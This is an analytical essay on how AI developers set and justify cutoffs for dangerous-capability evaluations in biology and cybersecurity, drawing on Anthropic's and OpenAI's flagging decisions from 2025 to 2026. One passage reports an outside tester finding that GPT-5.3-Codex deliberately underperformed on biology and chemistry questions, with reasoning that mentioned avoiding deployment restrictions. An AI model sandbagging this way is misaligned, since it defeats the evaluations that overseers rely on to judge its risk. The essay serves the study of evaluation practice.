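Developers whose models are well behind the leading ones may not need expensive evaluations. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for such developers. It clears a model that scores below a set limit on each of several cheap benchmarks, some for general ability and some for dangerous skills, provided the developer hasn't specially trained it on chemical or biological data. The training-data condition covers specialised models that a compute threshold or a general benchmark could miss.

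The template leaves the limits blank for developers to fill in, with instructions to set them well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024. For one set of questions about laboratory protocols, it gives reference scores of 79% for human experts and 57.4% for GPT-4o.

Reaching any one limit triggers fuller testing, so this is the "either" rule applied to many tests. It avoids missed detections but causes frequent false alarms. The template names eight example benchmarks. If each had a 10% false alarm rate and their errors were independent, 57% of harmless models would go on to the next stage. That is acceptable if few developers are close to the limits and the next stage is affordable, but a small company might struggle to pay for it.

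At the second stage, the developer looks for a task that any model with the dangerous capability could do, then tries hard to get the model to do it. If the model still can't, this is strong evidence that it lacks the capability. Failing one such task can be enough to clear a model, whereas at the first stage the model had to stay below every limit. If the developer can't rule the capability out, it must add safeguards or stop development, so an inconclusive result counts as a flag.

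Once a developer has reached this stage, it repeats the process at least every six months and whenever it trains a model with four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods. A model with three times the effective compute could gain a dangerous capability and go up to six months without a full evaluation.

A model that the first stage wrongly clears gets neither the fuller evaluation nor the safeguards. Under the template, it counts as safe to develop and deploy as far as catastrophic risk is concerned. The developer has to publish the benchmark scores with the model, so an outsider could notice a score suspiciously close to a limit. But if the developer has released the model's files, it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

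By late 2026, most new general-purpose models probably exceed at least one limit based on the early 2024 reference point, in which case the first stage flags nearly everything and saves little work. A developer could raise the limits to keep them below the newest leading models, but a model doesn't become less dangerous because others have overtaken it. Raising the limits is safe only if there is good evidence that models at the new level lack the capability.

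Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a similar method, in which a developer infers a new model's relative risk by comparing its scores with those of already evaluated models. This lets a small developer benefit from an expensive evaluation that a larger one paid for, but it also passes on the larger developer's errors. If that evaluation missed a dangerous capability in the older model, a new model could score slightly lower on every benchmark and still be dangerous.

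## The cutoffs that developers use

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a cost ratio or a prior for its dangerous capability evaluations. But both publish scores and reasons when they flag a model, and their decisions between May 2025 and September 2026 suggest roughly where they set their cutoffs.

### Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

Under Anthropic's policy in May 2025, a model needed AI Safety Level 3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained that the policy also required those safeguards for any model it had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" that threshold. A model could therefore need the safeguards even without evidence that it had reached the threshold.

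Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 and cleared Claude Sonnet 4. In the system card for the two models, a report on their testing, Anthropic gave these scores among others:

| Evaluation | Anthropic's cutoffs | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon | acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant risk from 5 times | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| First long virology task | safe below 50%, dangerous above 80% | 83% | 55% |
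| Second long virology task | safe below 50%, dangerous above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan, which the consulting firm Deloitte graded. People with only the internet averaged 25%, and people who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%. The uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic decided that it was too close to rule the capability out. That was sensible with groups this small, because the same Opus 4 score would have given an uplift of 2.86 if the internet group had averaged 22%.

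The decision to clear Sonnet 4 is harder to reconcile with the rule, because both of its virology scores fell between the two cutoffs, where Anthropic's procedure called for more evaluation. Anthropic cleared the model because it was much weaker than Opus 4 overall, gave novices less uplift, and did not worry the outside experts who tested it. If Anthropic had required every test to rule out the capability, it would have flagged both models.

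Test scores were also only part of the reason Anthropic flagged Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to put stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready early so that it had time to improve them. Protecting the model by default is what a developer should do when the prior odds exceed 1/L. Anthropic then used the tests to decide whether Sonnet 4 could do without the same protection.

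### ChatGPT agent in biology

In July 2025, OpenAI gave its first High rating in biology to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. On questions about correcting laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%. On practical laboratory knowledge, it scored higher than 80% of the PhD experts but lower than their consensus answers. It did no better than earlier models on virology.

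Outside testers found stronger signs of progress. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the system ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The system answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven other experts thought the system could help people with some laboratory experience, but they also found wrong details that could set them back by months.

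OpenAI mainly argued that its previous models were already close to the threshold, so several small gains could take a model past it even if no single gain looked important. This is a good reason not to compare each model only with the one before it. If five releases in a row each score 3 points higher than the last, the fifth model is 15 points above the starting point.

OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology the following month, using nearly the same wording, and by February 2026 it was treating its other recent models the same way.

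### GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the company's first High rating in cybersecurity, for a model that writes software. OpenAI studied past cyber attacks that did severe harm and found that each one required three skills: finding and exploiting flaws, carrying out whole attacks, and working consistently. It used one test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

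On a simulated network, it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, it scored 90% and its predecessor 87%. The two models did equally well on professional hacking puzzles. OpenAI called good results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level and said it was flagging the model as a precaution.

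The difference between this flagged model and the previous model, which was cleared, may have been very small. OpenAI had called GPT-5.2-Codex "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High, and later explained that it was not consistent enough. OpenAI tests consistency with CVE-Bench, which it ran on 34 tasks three times each, so the gap between 87% and 90% is about 3 attempts out of 102. Each score has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points even if the attempts are independent. If OpenAI based its decision on CVE-Bench, chance could easily have put either model on the other side of the cutoff. But OpenAI may have given more weight to the simulated network, where the gap was larger.

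Flagging a model only if it passes all three tests also fits poorly with a cautious rule, because a capable model that fails any one of them won't be flagged.

Irregular, an outside security company, found no clear difference between GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had flagged for cybersecurity, and GPT-5.2 Thinking, which it had not. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of the network attack challenges, 72% of those on finding and exploiting flaws, and 53% of those on avoiding detection. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 100%, 80% and 53%. Irregular ran the two models with different software, which may partly explain these results. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge in a separate set of multi-stage attacks.

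OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision less carefully than the system card did. Fortune (2026) quotes him as calling GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. This implies that the model has the ability, but OpenAI had said only that it could not rule that out.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied the same reasoning at the Critical level. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. After several days of testing and advice from experts, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met this definition. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)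 still called the evidence preliminary.

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the definition. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included the answers, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

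These results are much stronger evidence than any of the biology scores, because Astra did something very close to what OpenAI feared. The definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI still had to generalise from the few it described, but that is a much smaller inference than predicting an outbreak from a written virology test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release two days later, with extra safeguards.

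### What "cannot rule out" implies about costs

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that OpenAI has treated models as past a capability threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had reached it, even without direct evidence. The framework adds that passing some of OpenAI's tests "does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached".

Taken literally, the rule would flag every model, because no evaluation can rule out a capability completely. Since the developers do clear some models, they must treat some probability as low enough to ignore. Suppose that a developer flags any model with at least a 5% chance of having the capability. Since flagging is worthwhile only when the odds of having the capability exceed 1/L, the lowest L that justifies this is

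L = 0.95 / 0.05 = 19

Flagging at 5% makes sense only if a missed detection is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. It must be at least 4 times as bad to justify flagging at 20%, and at least 99 times as bad to justify flagging at 1%.

Flagging a model puts a lower limit on L, and clearing one puts an upper limit on it. Suppose Anthropic had thought there was a 5% chance that Opus 4 had the capability and a 1% chance that Sonnet 4 did. Flagging Opus 4 and clearing Sonnet 4 would then be consistent with any L between 19 and 99. These probabilities are invented, but if developers published their own, outsiders could work out the real limits and argue about them.

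The rule could also mean that a model with the capability would probably have scored higher, in which case the developer sets the cutoff to catch 95% of capable models. That fixes the sensitivity, whereas flagging at 5% fixes the probability that a model at the cutoff has the capability. The two policies can differ greatly. The table uses the two-distribution example, in which harmless models average 0 and capable ones average 2.

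| Prior probability | L implied by a sensitivity of 95% | Sensitivity when flagging at 5% | False alarm rate when flagging at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 360 | 57% | 3% |
| 10% | 33 | 92% | 27% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 99% | 68% |

If the capability is rare, a developer who flags at 5% misses 43% of capable models, which few people would call cautious. A developer who requires 95% sensitivity flags 36% of harmless models at every prior. When the capability is rare, this is worthwhile only if L is very high. For a new flagship with a prior of 10% or more, both policies catch most capable models and cause many false alarms.

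The developers' other choices suggest that they want high sensitivity. OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a model can't get a low score by refusing. GPT-5.3-Codex refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 8.3% of the questions on one biology test. Anthropic mostly tested versions of Opus 4 without the usual safeguards.

### The same rule at higher thresholds

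Safeguards usually cost more at a higher capability threshold, so it may be reasonable to require more evidence before flagging a model. Under the earlier formula for L, a developer should flag a model when the probability that it has the capability exceeds S/(eH), the cost of the safeguards divided by the harm they would prevent. Suppose this cutoff is 5% at the lower threshold. If the higher threshold's safeguards cost ten times as much but prevent only twice as much harm, the cutoff rises to 25%. If they also prevent ten times as much harm, it stays at 5%.

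Anthropic seems to have accepted weaker evidence when it said it could "confidently rule out" that Opus 4 had reached level 4, which covers substantial help to state weapons programmes. On a test that asked for creative solutions to biology problems, Opus 4 scored 45%, while SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 10%. Anthropic had no cutoff for this test and treated the score as weak evidence of safety because Sonnet 3.7 had scored 41%. Only four of the six computational biology tasks gave results clearly below the cutoff for ruling out danger. On one of the other two, half of the outputs from the two new models were above the cutoff, though Anthropic found that models could sometimes score well by looking up known answers. A single expert spent two days testing for level 4 and thought the model was unlikely to help other experts much.

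Anthropic would probably reply that Sonnet 3.7 was far below level 4 and Opus 4 was only slightly better on these tasks, so the prior probability that Opus 4 had reached level 4 was very low. That is a fair argument for one model, but Anthropic also warned that comparing each model with the last can hide gradual progress across a threshold. OpenAI cited the same problem as a reason to flag ChatGPT agent. In September 2026, Anthropic again split its decision, judging that Claude Opus 5.5 had passed one chemical and biological threshold but not the next.

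Astra is the best evidence that a developer will apply the rule even when that means pausing work and delaying a release, although some of the delay followed from the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI's response to Astra was looser than its written policy suggested. In the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards meeting a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra four days before it classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI could argue that it had specified adequate safeguards by then, but outsiders could not check this without a published Critical standard.

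### What a withdrawn flag would show

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the level 3 safeguards if the model turned out not to need them. If Anthropic removed them for that reason, it would be confirming a false alarm, and outsiders have almost no other way to learn of one. The trial of 153 novices included Opus 4, but it could not show whether the flag on any single model was correct.

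Estimating PPV by counting withdrawals would still be a mistake. Suppose a developer has flagged 20 models, 12 of them wrongly. It retests five of the 20, finds that three were false alarms, and withdraws those flags. Someone who counts the 17 remaining flags as correct would put the PPV at 85%, when it is 40%. The estimate should use only the five retested models, two of which (40%) have the capability. Developers would therefore need to publish how many flags they rechecked and how they chose them, as well as how many they withdrew. If a developer has withdrawn no flags, they could all be correct, or the developer may never have rechecked any.

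A developer has little reason to keep testing an old model. By the time it could finish a laboratory trial, it may have released a stronger model that needs the same safeguards. Running those safeguards also gives the developer experience that is useful for later models, even if the old model was flagged by mistake.

Correct flags are also easier to resolve than false ones. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion that Astra was Critical, because a few successful attacks were enough. To show that a model lacks a capability, a developer has to test it much more thoroughly and may never finish. Outsiders who looked only at resolved flags would therefore see too high a share of correct ones and overestimate the PPV. OpenAI's repeated biology flags add little evidence, since the models are closely related and took many of the same tests.

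### Why a score counts as safe

Critics complain that developers publish scores without showing why those scores are low enough to be safe. Anthropic's planning trial is an example. Its upper cutoff, for significant additional risk, was an uplift of 5 times, or a gain of 80 percentage points. The internet control group averaged 25%, so no model could have reached that cutoff. Even a perfect score in the AI group would have been an uplift of only 4 times and a gain of 75 points.

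The cutoff for the 33 weapons questions is also hard to justify. A model exactly as good as an expert should do better than experts on about half the questions, if ties are rare. Opus 4 did so on 17, which is close to what one would expect from an expert, yet Anthropic described this as "well below the threshold of concern". The threshold of concern at level 3 is about helping novices, and a novice with an expert-level adviser might already be dangerous. (Anthropic thought the human grading made this test unreliable.)

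OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes three cybersecurity cutoffs, but its text does not give the scores needed to pass. Readers can see that the model passed and its predecessor did not, but not how far either scored from the cutoffs. For one biology test on fixing laboratory errors, OpenAI does state a cutoff of 36.4%, which is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

Some cutoffs stop being informative once a model passes them. Anthropic had planned to rule out a certain level of software engineering skill if fewer than 20% of a model's attempts at a data-cleaning task succeeded. Opus 4 succeeded in 33% of its attempts and Sonnet 4 in 28%. Anthropic then called the test saturated and said it was no longer valid for ruling out the skill. It also called the Virology Capabilities Test saturated because even Sonnet 3.7 had outscored the experts.

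A developer can be right to drop a test, because a pass means little if harmless models pass almost as often as dangerous ones. But Anthropic thought Sonnet 3.7 was harmless because of its results on other tests, some of which had similar weaknesses. A developer who discards each test that a model passes will eventually have only the tests that it fails. To avoid this, the developer could decide in advance what counts as saturation and which harder test would replace the old one.

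*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the written safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, and the scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. If a company doesn't say how much risk it will accept, outsiders have no standard for judging whether its cutoff is too high. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. The grades cover what the companies promised, which may differ from what they do, and the researchers acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement.

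Developers have two main replies. Anthropic says some of its cutoffs and results are too sensitive to publish, but that it shares the full assessment with outside testers. This is reasonable for details that could help an attacker, but seems less convincing for a pass mark on a test whose questions are secret anyway. OpenAI says it bases its decisions on all the available evidence, including how reliable each test is, so no single score should be decisive. Weighing all the evidence is good statistical practice, but it makes an inconvenient result easy to explain away unless the developer records beforehand what each result would mean.

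### What outside evaluators have added

In response to the flag on Opus 4, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether such tests measure an amateur's ability to make a biological weapon at all. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for flagging ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence and recommended that other developers do the same.

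Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects like biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a goal that would explain this. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI had already flagged the model in biology, so the underperformance did not change that decision, but a similar model near a cutoff could be wrongly judged harmless.

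Outside evaluators still depend on the developer for access. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the system apparently changed and began answering after one short step of reasoning instead of a long series of searches. Its scores on two of the tests were lower than o3's. Someone who saw only those scores would have concluded that the new system was less capable than o3, but SecureBio may have been testing a weaker version of it.

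### Who pays for each error

A developer bears much of the harm from a false alarm, through delays, extra computation and lost customers. If the developer misses a dangerous capability, however, most of the victims will be other people. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore set the cutoff too high.

Suppose safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent $200 million of expected harm from a dangerous model. For society as a whole, L is 200/10 − 1 = 19, so the developer should flag a model when the probability that it is dangerous is above 5%. If the developer would bear only 10% of the harm, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation, its private L is 20/10 − 1 = 1, and it would flag the model only above 50%.

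Users also bear some of the cost of safeguards, which lowers the developer's cutoff. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. If users bear half of the $10 million, the developer's private L rises to 20/5 − 1 = 3, and it would flag above 25%. That cutoff is still too high in this example, but a developer that could pass nearly all the cost on to its users might flag too many models.

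Developers' decisions in 2025 and 2026 suggest that they give some weight to harm to others. Anthropic flagged Opus 4 even though the model's uplift score was in the acceptable range, and OpenAI delayed Astra before confirming the danger. But a flag may also benefit the developer, since customers can take it as a sign that the model is unusually capable. And most of these flags led to safeguards that the developer could adopt while still releasing the model, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would do if a flag meant cancelling a release.

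Outside oversight could make developers give more weight to harm to others, but their own policies provide little of it. Seven of the 12 companies in the SaferAI study scored zero on internal audits, and most kept wide discretion over important decisions such as pausing development. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, but what counts as a violation is legally unclear, and a company can lower its risk of a fine by promising less.
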